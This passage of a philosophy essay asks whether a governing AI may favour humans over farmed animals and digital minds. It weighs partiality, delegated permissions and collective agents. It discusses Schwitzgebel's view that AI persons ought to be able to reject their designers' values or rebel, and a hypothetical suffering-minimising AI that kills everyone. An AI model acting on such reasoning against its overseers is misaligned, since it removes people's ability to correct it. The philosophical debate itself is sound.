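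Williams asks what it would be like to take on all that suffering, with every creature's pain as vivid to you, and as closely tied to what you do, as your own. He says that even a few seconds would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who properly understood the suffering and acted on that understanding would destroy the planet if they could. Against utilitarians, he concludes that concern for animals is a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests. People have reasons to extend it, but they can't care equally about all suffering and stay sane.

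Savulescu remarks that Singer manages to exist while trying to do that. Grau replies that Singer only recognises a duty to care equally, which is different from feeling everyone's pain. This distinction seems to help Singer more than Williams. A doctor in a busy emergency department treats the worst injuries first, whoever has them. She doesn't need to feel every patient's pain to do this, and would probably do it worse if she did.

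Singer and Savulescu also object that only an observer who cares about nothing except suffering would want to destroy the world. Suppose that a year on earth contains 100 units of suffering and 130 of happiness. An observer who wants to minimise suffering prefers an empty planet, because it contains none. An observer who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering prefers the earth as it is, because its balance is 30 and an empty planet's is 0.

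Grau doubts that the happiness would be much comfort to someone who felt all the suffering. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death. But Grau admits that refusing to create such a world is different from killing everyone in one that already exists. The observer's torment is also mainly evidence about the observer, since most people's lives may be worth living even if nobody could bear to feel all of them at once.

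#### An observer that can act

Williams points out that the ideal observer only observes. A governing AI might know almost as much and could also act, so destroying the planet would become a real possibility rather than a thought experiment. If its makers told it only to minimise suffering, killing everyone painlessly would be a very effective way to do so.

Counting happiness too makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the year's happiness came to 90 units instead of 130, the balance would be minus 10 and the empty planet would again rank higher. Nobody knows whether the world's wild and farmed animals experience more happiness than suffering in total. An impartialist who wants a firmer guarantee can add a ban on killing that protects every moral patient. This is still impartial, because impartiality doesn't require maximising total welfare by any available means.

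A governing AI would also make it harder to avoid the question of whether to protect wild animals from each other. Much of their suffering comes from other animals, so an impartialist seems committed to protecting gazelles from lions. Utilitarians have usually answered that people have better uses for their time. Williams thought this was a feeble rationalisation, and that the real objection to policing nature is that the idea is crazy. A governing AI might have plenty of time to do it, and some impartialists would welcome that. In a 2010 newspaper column that Grau quotes, McMahan was inclined to think that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to go extinct.

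So Williams gives people good reason to be careful about what they ask an impartial AI to do. But an AI can avoid emptying the planet without favouring humans, because an empty planet would be bad for happy dogs and elephants too. An AI that minimised suffering would close the sheds, and so would one that maximised the balance of happiness while refusing to kill anyone, so the choice about meat doesn't depend on which of these goals the AI has.

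### Visitors from space

Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had used such visitors to argue for vegetarianism. He reasoned that if humans may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then visitors as far above us in intelligence as we are above pigs may eat us. Williams thinks this is at best an objection to one argument for eating meat. A meat-eater may care about how much pigs understand, and not about how far they fall short of humans. And if the visitors did propose to eat us, Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their right to do so, and that people would simply defend themselves, as they would against a tiger.

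Other visitors are harder to deal with. In one of Williams's cases they are benevolent but disgusting, with faces that seem to be seething with worms, and they want to live closely with us. Some philosophers would say that their kindness matters morally and their looks don't. But suppose that they also want, gently, to make the rest of the world more disgusting. Humans and aliens might agree on every universal moral principle and still be unable to live together. Williams suggests that they might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance.

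In the next case the visitors are reasonably good-looking, very kind, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist with a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

Williams thinks the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to species loyalty, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already act on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to say so, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

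Finally, suppose that the wise and fair-minded visitors conclude that humans will never improve, and that this part of the universe would be better without them. Williams doesn't see how the collaborators could be sure that the visitors were wrong. Any reluctance they felt might, by their own standards, be one more selfish prejudice. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

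Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that removing humanity could be the only way to prevent much greater misery, but he thinks we should accept our removal if it were. Savulescu says that people could have strong self-interested reasons to resist, much as a soldier might have reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether someone who rejects the human prejudice could think that resistance was *morally* justified.

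Savulescu would have done better to answer that a being of any species may usually defend itself against someone trying to kill it. If humans invaded a peaceful alien planet, the aliens could resist on the same grounds. People who accept this don't need species loyalty to justify fighting back. Singer, however, can't treat this permission as a fixed rule, because he judges acts by their consequences.

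Self-defence gives people less reason to resist the managers, who have no plan to hurt anyone. An impartialist can count people's attachment to their own ways of life as an interest, but if the managers are right about the benefits of peace, that interest may not be enough to justify resistance. Many people would still want to resist because these are *our* ways of life, and Williams's appeal to loyalty is most persuasive here.

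### Eight billion strangers

Loyalty to a species might get its moral force from a relationship between its members. McMahan accepts that some relationships give people reasons for partiality, and he asks whether shared species is one of them. Parenthood clearly matters in this way, but shared membership of the animal kingdom doesn't, and contemporary liberals regard shared race as a pernicious basis for loyalty. McMahan thinks shared species is most like shared race, since both are purely biological. Unlike parenthood, shared species isn't a personal relationship. It also doesn't depend on shared values, because some humans with severe cognitive impairments can't share our values any more than animals can.

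Several philosophers reply that humans share much more than biology. Stephen Mulhall, for example, writes of a common life with language and culture. McMahan answers with the example of Lupa and Remus, two dogs who belonged to the philosopher George Pitcher. Pitcher and his partner loved them like children, and the dogs were devoted in return and took a fuller part in human life than some severely impaired humans can. If a being's claim on us depends on how much of our life it shares, then hunter-gatherers whose language and customs we don't know also have a weaker claim than our neighbours. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, replies that belonging to a *kind* that typically shares language and culture can matter, even for someone who doesn't share them himself. But two people can belong to the same kind without having the sort of relationship that friends have.

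Pugh and colleagues look for a ground for favour in human history. They change the burning building case again, putting an ordinary human in one room and the benevolent alien in the other. They find it plausible that you are permitted to save the human. They tentatively explain this by saying that humans developed the capacities that make them persons over a long history they shared only with one another. This is a weaker tie than a daughter has with the father who brought her up, since nobody alive today helped invent language.

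Pugh and colleagues accept that a tie like this gives only weak reasons. In their example, the human and the alien have equally much to lose, so a weak reason is enough to decide between them. They think such reasons apply only after we have met our stricter duties to non-human persons, which would include any digital minds that are persons. They note that McMahan doubts that shared species matters at all, but thinks that if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans and would not reduce what we owe to animals. Qi, in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, is more sympathetic to the idea that shared species matters, but denies that our obligations to fellow humans always put their interests above comparable interests of animals.

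If "marginally more" means a weight of 1.1, it falls far short of the 17.5 needed to keep the sheds open.

McMahan also compares humanity with the nation, arguing that a nation gives people a sense of identity and belonging but being human doesn't, because it doesn't set us apart from anything. Grau thinks that people do identify as human, and that the natural way to calm a nationalist is to say "But we are all human beings!" That plea is meant to include people whom the nationalist would leave out. If digital minds became part of everyday life, people could start to use the same words to exclude them.

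### Loyalty in a dominant group

Williams claims less than his title might suggest. He thinks species loyalty is a coherent ethical idea, and he is clearly attached to it. But he accepts that people can argue about its merits, as they do about other group loyalties, and he doesn't say how much more a human should count. He also grants that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies toward other animals". Grau shares his outlook and finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". Two of the most committed defenders of the human prejudice therefore offer little help to anyone who wants factory farming to continue.

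Such a person would also have to get round the ban on harming. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. A claim of that kind might be enough if it also meant that chickens had no right against being confined and killed. Loyalty alone would not be enough, because people who are loyal to their own town still may not raid the next one.

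The visitors in Williams's cases are also powerful, since they have crossed space to get here, and the humans who side with their own species are trying not to be eaten, reformed or wiped out. A governing AI that favoured humans would put them in the visitors' position, with overwhelming power on their side.

Williams observes that many critically minded people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He calls it a good question why, but doesn't answer it. Part of the answer is probably that loyalty has different effects in the two cases. Under Franco, Basques who kept their language alive were protecting it from a government that was trying to suppress it. Loyalty to Spain among the officials suppressing it strengthened the side that already had power.

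Loyalty can also make a dominant group careless about everyone else. In *The ethics of killing*, McMahan suggests that partiality towards humans tends to make people less sensitive to the lives of other sentient beings, much as national solidarity often makes them less sensitive to the lives of foreigners. In *Our Fellow Creatures* he considers the argument that species loyalty is worth having because it protects severely impaired humans, and replies that the animals it harms far outnumber those humans.

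A defender of human-favouring AI could reply that humans are less secure than this suggests, and that building such an AI is an act of resistance. Without one, humans may end up governed by an impartial AI much like Williams's managers. It would be kind and competent, but it might decide that some human customs cause too much trouble to keep.

This is a reasonable fear, but dealing with it may not require much extra weight for humans. Suppose that killing all 8 billion people would somehow give the 70 billion farm animals their 140 billion units, and that each person would lose 1,000 units by dying. The human loss would be 8,000 billion units, so even an AI that gave humans no extra weight would refuse. When human lives are at stake, impartial reasons will usually protect them. A large weight makes the most difference where humans have little at stake and others have a lot, as with eating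 meat.

Digital minds could be an exception, because there might be so many of them. If 20 trillion of them each gained one unit of welfare from humanity's disappearance, their gain would exceed the human loss, and an AI that simply added up welfare would need to give humans a weight above 2.5 to spare them. But a ban on killing any moral patient would also protect humans, along with the digital minds. To keep an AI from managing human culture, people could ask for a guaranteed right to live in their own way or for the power to overrule it, neither of which requires the AI to put minor human interests above an animal's life.

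Digital minds might differ from animals in another way that mattered to Williams. He says the only moral question about animals is how humans should treat them, since animals can't speak for themselves and humans will always act as their trustees. But if visitors could argue and live by rules, he says, someone who thought the only question was how to treat *them* would have "seriously underestimated the problem, both ethically and, probably, prudentially". *Slandering Speciesism*, which defends favouring fellow humans, likewise holds that we would have to accept all members of another species as our moral equals if some of them could make agreements with us and claims on us. If the household software could object to its own deletion, its owners would owe it an answer, and "we're human" might not be a good enough one.

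## Whether the makers' permission passes to the AI

The third premise of the transfer argument is that people may build an AI to do for them whatever they may do themselves. This is easy to accept because people already delegate so much, but some permissions can't be handed over. A father who may buy his daughter a bicycle may also send a friend to buy it or have software order it. But while a woman may forgive the man who robbed her, her neighbour can't do it for her.

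A permission to favour one's own depends on facts about a particular person, such as what she would give up or whom she has raised. So if an AI favours humans, we need to know whose permission it is using, which depends on whether the AI is an agent with nothing of its own at stake, an agent with projects, or a tool.

### An agent with nothing at stake

Suppose the governing AI makes decisions but has no welfare, so nothing that happens is good or bad for it. Scheffler's prerogative lets an agent decline to do what is best if others would lose no more by her declining than *M* times what she would sacrifice by doing it. This AI never sacrifices anything, so the prerogative never excuses it when others would lose.

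In the choice about meat, closing the sheds would reduce people's welfare by 8 billion units a year and spare the animals a loss of 140 billion. People and animals are all "others" to the AI, so keeping the sheds open means a net loss to others of 132 billion units a year. A human dictator who liked chicken could multiply her own loss of one unit by *M*, but the AI would lose nothing itself if the sheds closed, and zero multiplied by *M* can't outweigh 132 billion.

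The makers could try to give the AI a stake by building it to suffer whenever people go without something they enjoy. If *M* is 10, closing the sheds would have to make the AI worse off by 13.2 billion units a year before it could keep them open under the prerogative. That is more than everyone on earth gets from the better meat. The makers would also have caused this suffering themselves, so they could hardly cite it as a reason to keep the sheds.

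The other grounds of partiality do not give this AI permission to favour humans either. Nothing gives it a reason to go on existing, so it has no ground projects, and it is hard to see how it could value a friendship.

### An agent with projects

If the AI has a welfare and cares about things, then Stroud's argument that morality must leave agents some room for their projects would apply to the AI's own projects. An AI that had spent thirty years on number theory might be allowed to keep a few data centres for it, even if people could make better use of them. And if loyalty to one's own kind is a good reason for favour, the AI's own kind is presumably other AIs. So the better these arguments work for agents in general, the more freedom a governing AI would have to put humans second.

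Humans might themselves be the AI's project. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. Klara has roughly human intelligence and feelings and is devoted to a disabled girl, Josie. If Klara were real, she would seem to have as much right to put Josie first as a human friend would.

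But Klara is attached to Josie, not to humans in general. Thomas Douglas (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2019) argues that love plausibly requires attachment to a particular individual. He imagines a parent who showers a child with affection but wouldn't care if another child took her place, and we wouldn't call that love. Similarly, an AI's devotion to humans plausibly wouldn't be love if the AI didn't mind which humans they were.

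A very capable AI might get to know all eight billion people and become attached to each of them. It could presumably get to know chickens too. If it loved only the people, that would probably be because its makers had designed it that way, and it's unclear whether a commitment that someone else installed can make it permissible for the AI to favour people.

### A tool, and the people who use it

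The makers might say that the AI is just a tool. When a woman drives to her mother's house, the permission to favour her mother is hers, and the car needs none of its own. If the AI is like the car, the third premise is nearly trivial.

The tool is also bound by the limits of its users' permissions. People may favour themselves, their families and their friends, but belonging to the same species seems to add little to that permission. An AI that served everyone would therefore be acting on eight billion permissions to favour different people, many of which conflict. For example, two parents are each permitted to put their own daughter before the other's.

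People's permissions to favour their own don't conflict where animals are concerned. If each person may count her own dinner *M* times, an AI acting for everybody could count all human dinners *M* times. But pooling the permissions doesn't make them stronger. Each person's share of the animals' loss is 17.5 units, against one unit of better taste for her, so the AI could keep the sheds open only if *M* were at least 17.5.

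People can also decline to use a permission, so someone who builds a tool for humanity can't assume that everyone wants it to be partial. Suppose that *M* is 20, which is enough to keep the sheds open, but that 2 billion people don't want their permission used against animals. The AI would then count 6 billion units of human benefit at 20 times their value and 2 billion at face value. The total, 122 billion, is less than the animals' 140 billion, so the sheds would close.

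Most of the people whom a governing AI would serve haven't been born yet, which weakens the case further. Douglas describes a couple who win £10,000 and save it for the education of a child they haven't yet conceived, instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. He argues that the usual justifications for parental partiality give the couple weaker reasons to favour the child than they would if the child existed. If that is true of a couple's own future child, it is presumably also true of strangers in 2300.

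A defender could avoid adding up individual permissions by saying that humanity as a whole may favour its own members. This defence depends on whether a group can have a permission that isn't just the sum of its members' permissions.

### Whether a group can have a permission of its own

In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020), Stephanie Collins argues that a moral demand is never excessive for a group as such. She defines a collective agent as a group of people who have committed to a shared way of making decisions, such as a company or a charity. It can want things that none of its members want. If the curators of an art gallery each prefer a different kind of older art, they may compromise on contemporary art, and the gallery may keep that policy for years.

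Many people feel that morality can ask too much of such groups. Peter Singer, who is famous for the heavy demands he places on individuals, has said that art galleries needn't give their revenue to the poor, because they exist for a different purpose. Collins looks for something that would justify this excuse.

Hardship for a group's members does not count as hardship for the group itself. A charity that campaigns for justice may work its staff to exhaustion while fully achieving its own aims. The exhaustion still matters, and may even cancel the charity's duty, but it harms the staff as private people. Similarly, if closing the sheds makes dinner worse for eight billion people, there are eight billion individual losses and no further loss to "humanity" that would give them extra weight.

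Collins then takes three defences of individual permission and asks whether they work for groups.

Garrett Cullity's defence starts from our duties to help each other. Most people think that if I could easily put you back in touch with a long-lost friend, I should. But I could hardly have a duty to help you do something you weren't permitted to do, so you must be permitted to spend time on your friend. If you may spend time on your friend, I may spend time on mine. Collins replies that we have no such intuitions about groups. The law may require technology companies to share code, but it does so because sharing benefits the economy. Employers may owe their staff parental leave, but a company can't have children, so helping its staff raise theirs doesn't entitle it to a similar project.

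Liam Murphy argues from fairness that people who have done their share to end poverty may refuse to make up for those who haven't, because nobody would have to give up much if everybody did their share. Collins points out that nearly all philosophers who write about group agents think only individuals matter for their own sake, which makes it hard to see how asking too much of an oil company could wrong it. Treating all oil companies equally might also mean asking every one of them to stop selling oil. Murphy's argument is even harder to apply to humanity, because no other group is leaving it with more than its share of the work.

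That leaves Williams's ground projects and Scheffler's personal point of view. Several philosophers think that these matter only in conscious beings, which would exclude groups. Neither Williams nor Scheffler bases his argument on consciousness, so Collins appeals instead to where a group's point of view comes from. A group's founders impose a decision procedure on it from outside, and its convictions come from that procedure. Parents influence their children heavily, but they can't install a procedure that determines what their children will care about. People therefore have fuller agency over their projects than groups have over theirs.

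This last argument doesn't fully support Collins's conclusion. It shows that we have what she calls "weaker reason" to protect a group's projects, which is compatible with having some reason. She also says that nearly all groups can change their own rules, so a college whose fellows have been rewriting its statutes for four hundred years doesn't seem to be under its founders' control.

Collins had earlier treated groups more like people. In the 2016 paper *Collectives' Duties and Individuals' Duties: A Parity Argument*, she and Holly Lawford-Smith compared a person's deepest aims, such as being a dedicated parent, with a company's search for oil or a church's mission to worship and win converts. If such aims limit a person's moral duties, parity suggests that they also limit a group's.

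The church is the most persuasive case. It seems too much to ask a congregation to sell its building and disband to pay for malaria nets, but this is probably because the worshippers would lose something they love. Collins imagines that every Swede stops caring about Sweden's sense of community while the state remains committed to preserving it. It is hard to see why anyone should then make sacrifices for what the state wants.

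Even if the parity argument is right, it doesn't apply to humanity, because humanity isn't a collective agent. Eight billion people haven't all committed themselves to a shared way of making decisions. The company that built the governing AI would be a collective agent, but its permission would cover its own aims, such as selling software.

#### How far a trained AI resembles a company

Collins's point about origins also applies to the AI, if it is an agent with projects. Its developers choose what it learns from, reward the behaviour they want, and can keep adjusting it until they are satisfied. In this respect training an AI is like founding a company. But the developers don't insert its convictions directly, and like parents, they often get results they didn't expect.

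*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes Emma, a hypothetical digital mind based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as a kind of average of them, and her developers spend the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity adjusting her until she can think coherently. Her mind ends up much like a person's, but her makers can confine her, watch her and modify her goals. If they edited her to love humans above everyone else, that love would in some sense be hers. By Collins's reasoning, though, it would have a weaker claim to protection than a love she had come to by herself.

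Someone might excuse a human-favouring AI because it can't act against its design. Collins allows groups this kind of excuse. A basketball team that decides by consensus, for example, has no duty to turn itself into a knitting circle overnight, because it can't. But she adds that when a group can't do what is needed, other people nearby will usually have a duty to change it or shut it down. In the AI's case, those people would include its makers, who could also have designed it differently.

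### Nannies, bodyguards and defence lawyers

People often favour someone on another person's behalf, seemingly without needing a prerogative of their own. A nanny gives Tom his lunch before she thinks about hungrier children elsewhere, even if feeding them first would be no sacrifice for her. If she may do this with nothing of her own at stake, perhaps an AI may too.

The nanny's permission to favour Tom comes mainly from her agreement with his parents. Douglas lists contracts among the relationships that can give people reasons to be partial. If I have agreed to share my lottery winnings with you, I have a reason to favour you when I hand out the money, plausibly even if this doesn't do the most good. But Tom's parents can only authorise the nanny to do what they could rightly do themselves, which doesn't include taking another child's lunch. The arrangement is also acceptable partly because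 most other children have someone to feed them. If a toddler with no adult nearby starts choking, the nanny has to leave Tom's sandwich and help.

A bodyguard may shield his client from a gunman and leave the other guests to look after themselves. His contract explains why he protects his client first. He may shoot the gunman because the gunman is trying to murder someone, not because of the contract, and any guest may do the same. He may not drag a waiter in front of his client, however much the client is paying.

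The defence lawyer's permission to favour her client depends most on what other people are doing. She may argue for the acquittal of a man she thinks is guilty, and try to make an honest witness look unreliable. People usually justify this by saying that trials go better when each side has an advocate and somebody impartial decides between them. The same loyalty to her client would be corrupt if there were no prosecutor and she chose the verdict herself.

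A governing AI that favours humans would be like a lawyer who also chooses the verdict. It would have no rival of equal power, and animals would have no advocate who could stop it. Its makers could set up a second AI to argue for animals, which seems a good idea. But something would still have to decide between the two, and if the comparison with a court justifies the arrangement, the decider should be impartial.

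How easily a permission to favour someone can be delegated also depends on what justifies it. A permission based on a contract is easier to delegate than one based on love. Douglas quotes the philosopher John Cottingham, who thinks that people may favour their loved ones because doing so is an essential part of loving them. A father who has a machine choose his daughter's presents, read her stories and comfort her at night is no longer doing much of what Cottingham considers essential to loving her, even if she gets excellent care.

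### Acting on someone else's permission to live

Philosophers who write about self-defence have argued over a closely related problem. In an example from Robert Nozick, someone has pushed a man down a well, and you are at the bottom. The man will survive the fall but crush you unless you vaporise him with your ray gun. Many people think you may fire, though he has done nothing wrong.

In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Quong explains this with a permission much like Scheffler's. He thinks morality has to let people give their own lives more weight than those lives have from an impersonal standpoint. The falling man has the same permission, so if he has a ray gun too, he may shoot back.

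Suppose a stranger stands at the top of the well with a third ray gun. If the falling man had lost his right not to be attacked, the stranger could take your side. Quong denies that the falling man has lost this right. He thinks you both have the same moral status, and each of you may put your own life first. The stranger's life isn't in danger, so he has nothing of his own to put first. You and the falling man are both permitted to fire, so your permission gives the stranger no reason to side with you.

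Your mother would be in a different position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), such permissions may also cover people with a special relationship to the defender. The entry adds that Seth Lazar, another philosopher, bases the extra weight on duties to loved ones, so a defender *must* give it. On either view, someone who fires on your behalf needs a tie to you, and your own permission isn't enough.

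Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, rejects Quong's account but also thinks that ties matter. In Quong's example, a runaway trolley is about to kill your child, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a trapped man. Steinhoff agrees that you may divert it, but denies that this is because you value your child more. He argues that you have a duty to protect her, and that you would still have it if you secretly wanted her dead for her money.

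To show that caring about someone isn't enough, Steinhoff describes a fan who would give his life for Albert, a rock star he has never met. A tiger is chasing Albert and another man, Bernie, towards a boat that can save only one of them. Bernie is faster, so the fan shoots him. This is plainly wrong, however sincere the fan's devotion. An AI that simply cared more about humans would be like the fan, and would need a duty to protect them to be like the parent.

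Third parties sometimes seem free to act on another person's permission. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, music lovers have connected your body to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Nearly everyone agrees that you may unplug yourself. Quong thinks this is partly because people may favour themselves. Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist never had a right to stay connected, and that no Western legal system would make you compensate his dependants.

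If you were too weak to reach the tube, most people would probably think a passing doctor may unplug you. Steinhoff can explain this easily, since the doctor violates nobody's rights. The doctor's permission is harder to explain if yours comes from the special weight you may give your own life, because the doctor's life isn't affected. So people may be able to pass on a permission more freely when the act violates nobody's rights.

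The chicken sheds don't look like a case of this kind, because the violinist is using your body, whereas on farms people use the chickens' bodies. Quong's permission doesn't extend to using others in this way. On his view, you may vaporise the falling man because you would be fine if he weren't there, but you may not grab a bystander as a shield, because you would be gaining from his presence. People who eat chicken also gain from the chickens' presence. If Quong's limit protects animals at all, it rules out farming them for a slightly better dinner, so there would be no permission to do this for an AI to inherit.

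### What an AI might owe its makers

The trolley example suggests a better defence of human-favouring AI. Perhaps the AI would have its own duties towards humans, much as a parent has towards a child, and so could favour them without relying on a permission that belongs to someone else.

The AI might have such duties out of gratitude to people for creating it, but if making someone creates special duties, they seem to fall mainly on the maker. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might owe special concern to the AI systems we create, because we will be responsible for their existence and features. Grown children may owe their parents something too, though usually for years of care and not just for having been born. The AI would owe that kind of debt to the particular people who built it and looked after it, a tiny part of humanity.

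The AI could instead promise to put humans first. That promise would bind it only if it could have refused, and its makers may have made sure that it couldn't. Also, while the makers are designing the AI, it has promised nothing and owes nothing, so its duties can't permit them to make it partial. As Douglas notes, the fact that you and I will later agree to comment on each other's papers doesn't yet give me the usual reason to comment on yours. At most, the makers could say they are preparing the AI for duties they expect it to have.

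Duties to protect people have limits. A son might have a duty to pay for his mother's operation, but he may not rob the neighbours to do it.

### AI persons built to defer

If the AI has roughly the moral standing of a human, its makers may wrong it by designing it to put humans first. Klara would gladly die to make Josie's life slightly better, and Schwitzgebel calls creating her "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity". She is happy and makes other people happier, but her makers have left her unable to see that she matters as much as Josie does.

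Schwitzgebel takes a more extreme case from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which a talking cow comes to the table, recommends parts of its own body and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. One diner is horrified and asks for a salad, but another diner and the cow argue that it is better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks the cow's enthusiasm may make things worse, because the cow doesn't understand that its life is worth more than a meal.

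His argument uses strong definitions. An AI is safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. A safe and aligned AI can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both, so no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned. In his example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child may be admirable, but it would be a mistake to give his life to save the child's left hand. A fully safe AI would have to make that sacrifice as well.

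Steve Petersen, who defends designing AI servants, compares them to employees. If a person can reflect and decide that he is happy washing dishes, an AI could be designed to do the same. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of Cam, who has cleaned up in the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s and rides his motorcycle on weekends. Cam likes his job, but he could leave if conditions got worse, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. A robot like Cam would not lack self-respect, but it wouldn't be safe or aligned.

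Other philosophers object to AI servants for different reasons. Mark Walker calls creating them slavery, Bartek Chomansky thinks it shows a manipulative character, and Adam Bales argues that it violates their autonomy. Classical utilitarians will probably disagree with all of them because, as Schwitzgebel admits, a world full of delighted AI servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. He relies partly on the intuition that the world would be better if Klara recognised her own worth, even if nothing else changed, and he accepts that this won't persuade readers who don't share it.

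His objection limits how an AI person may rank itself against humans, but it doesn't directly limit how it may rank chickens. A self-respecting AI could count itself and every human as equals and still rank all of them far above farm animals. But it couldn't give humans extra weight against all other beings, because it would be one of those beings.

The makers can avoid the objection by building an AI that isn't a person. Schwitzgebel recommends this to anyone who wants a safe and aligned system, and he advises against building systems whose moral standing is unclear. But an AI with no welfare has nothing to sacrifice, and so no prerogative of its own.

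Schwitzgebel allows an exception that could apply to a governing AI. He thinks it could be reasonable to create one superintelligent, humanlike AI that was safe and aligned if that were the only way to save all of humanity. This would justify designing the AI not to harm people, but not designing it to keep the sheds open, since slightly worse meat wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

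## What partiality costs when one agent decides for all

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that the permission to favour humans still holds when the AI acting on it governs everyone. One objection is that partiality is tolerable only because each person affects so few others. A mother who spends the evening on her own child affects almost no one else, whereas an AI that favoured humanity in the same way would decide how all other beings live.

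### The scale test

Suppose *M* is 10, so people may give their own losses ten times the weight of others' losses. A man spares himself a loss of 1 unit, and others lose 10 as a result, which is the most he is permitted to impose. If a billion people each do the same, they spare themselves 1 billion units in total and others lose 10 billion, so the ratio is still ten to one. The ratio is also the same if a governing AI makes the choice for all of them.

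So the size of the AI's reach isn't by itself a good objection to its partiality. Anyone who thinks that one AI may not impose a loss of 10 billion units on others has to explain why a billion people together may. People do expect officials to be more impartial than parents, but that expectation comes from the official's role. If scale matters, it must be because something else changes with it.

One such change is that nobody else can help when the AI doesn't. Suppose a stranger with a flat tyre will lose 40 units unless someone stops for her, and you would lose 2 by stopping. With *M* at 10, you may drive on if her expected loss is no more than 20. On a busy road there might be a four in five chance that another driver will stop, so her expected loss if you drive on is 8, and you may do it. On an empty road she would lose the full 40, so you must stop. A governing AI is always in the position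 of the driver on the empty road, so even with the same *M* it has less freedom to put its favourites first than someone whose inaction others can make up for.

Under a human-favouring AI, the losses would also fall on the same beings every time. When people favour their friends and children, the stranger who loses out is usually someone else's friend or child, and may gain from partiality at other times. A farmed chicken would lose whenever its interests conflicted with a strong enough human preference, and would never be favoured itself. If 10 billion units of loss are spread over 10 billion beings, each loses 1. If they all fall on 10 million beings, each loses 1,000, as much as a person lost by dying in an earlier example. Scheffler's formula adds up the losses and so treats these cases alike, but most people would find the second much worse.

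People can often escape each other's favouritism, but nobody can leave a governing AI's rule. A waiter whose boss gives the best shifts to his nephews can look for another job, and if enough waiters leave, the boss may have to stop.

Unlike a boss, a governing AI might also never retire, so its choices could be permanent. Permanence doesn't change the ratio either, since a thousand years of sheds would also bring a thousand years of nicer dinners. Permanence is dangerous because people may be wrong about how much favour is justified. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) urges anyone defending a special privilege for humans to look first at the history of similar views, which were once widely accepted and used to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Later generations were able to reject those views. If the makers of a governing AI fix its weight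 for humans at 20, and their grandchildren decide it should have been 2, the sheds will stay open unless someone still has the power to correct the AI.

These differences also strengthen the case for a ban on harming. Scheffler considers basing the ban on the effects of a general practice of harming instead of a single act. This would mean comparing what everyone gains from a ban with what the people it restrains lose. He thinks the comparison could plausibly favour the ban, though he doesn't work out how to weigh the two sides. For a governing AI, the act and the practice are nearly the same, because one decision about the sheds settles what happens in all of them.

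A sceptic could reply that chickens have never had these protections. Power is spread among billions of people today, yet farmed chickens still fill the sheds. They can't leave, and few people step in to help. Life under a human-favouring AI might therefore be no worse for them than life under humans.

That may be true, but dispersed power has at least let minorities act. Switzerland got rid of battery cages for hens about twenty years before the European Union did, without first having to persuade the rest of the world. The sceptic is also making the wrong comparison. People who can build a governing AI that favours humans can presumably build an impartial one, which would close the sheds, so the harm to chickens from choosing the human-favouring AI should be measured against that future.

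### Two parents

Partiality can also be bad for the people it is supposed to help. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that common-sense morality is often collectively self-defeating. It gives people different aims, such as Ann's aim of looking after her child and Ben's aim of looking after his. In some situations, if everyone does what best serves their own aims, everyone's aims are achieved less well than they would have been otherwise.

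Suppose that Ann and Ben can't communicate, and that each can give either 5 units to their own child or 10 to the other's.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ann's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps her own child | Ann's child gets 5, Ben's gets 5 | Ann's child gets 15, Ben's gets 0 |
| Ann helps Ben's child | Ann's child gets 0, Ben's gets 15 | Ann's child gets 10, Ben's gets 10 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann's child gets 5 more units if she helps her own child, and Ben is in the same position. If both put their own child first, each child gets 5, though each could have had 10.

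Ann might say that she has done her duty and that the result is merely unfortunate. Parfit accepts a reply like this from people who believe in acting out of self-interest, because their theory is about what is rational for one person. But he thinks that on most views morality is a collective code, which tells us how we should *all* act, and that such a code fails if everyone achieves their moral aims less well by following it. He adds that common-sense morality comes close to implying this. If Ann and Ben could talk, each could do best for their own child by promising to help the other's, provided the other promised too.

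He criticises the duty to put one's own child first. If Ann merely has permission to do so, she is free to help Ben's child instead, but unless Ben then helps Ann's child, that child will get nothing.

In Parfit's most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. Parfit accepts that a loving parent may find it impossible to let her own child die, and he thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children, even if four more children die as a result. He is less willing to excuse governments, which he thinks should be able to stop putting their own citizens first whenever this would be better for the citizens of every country.

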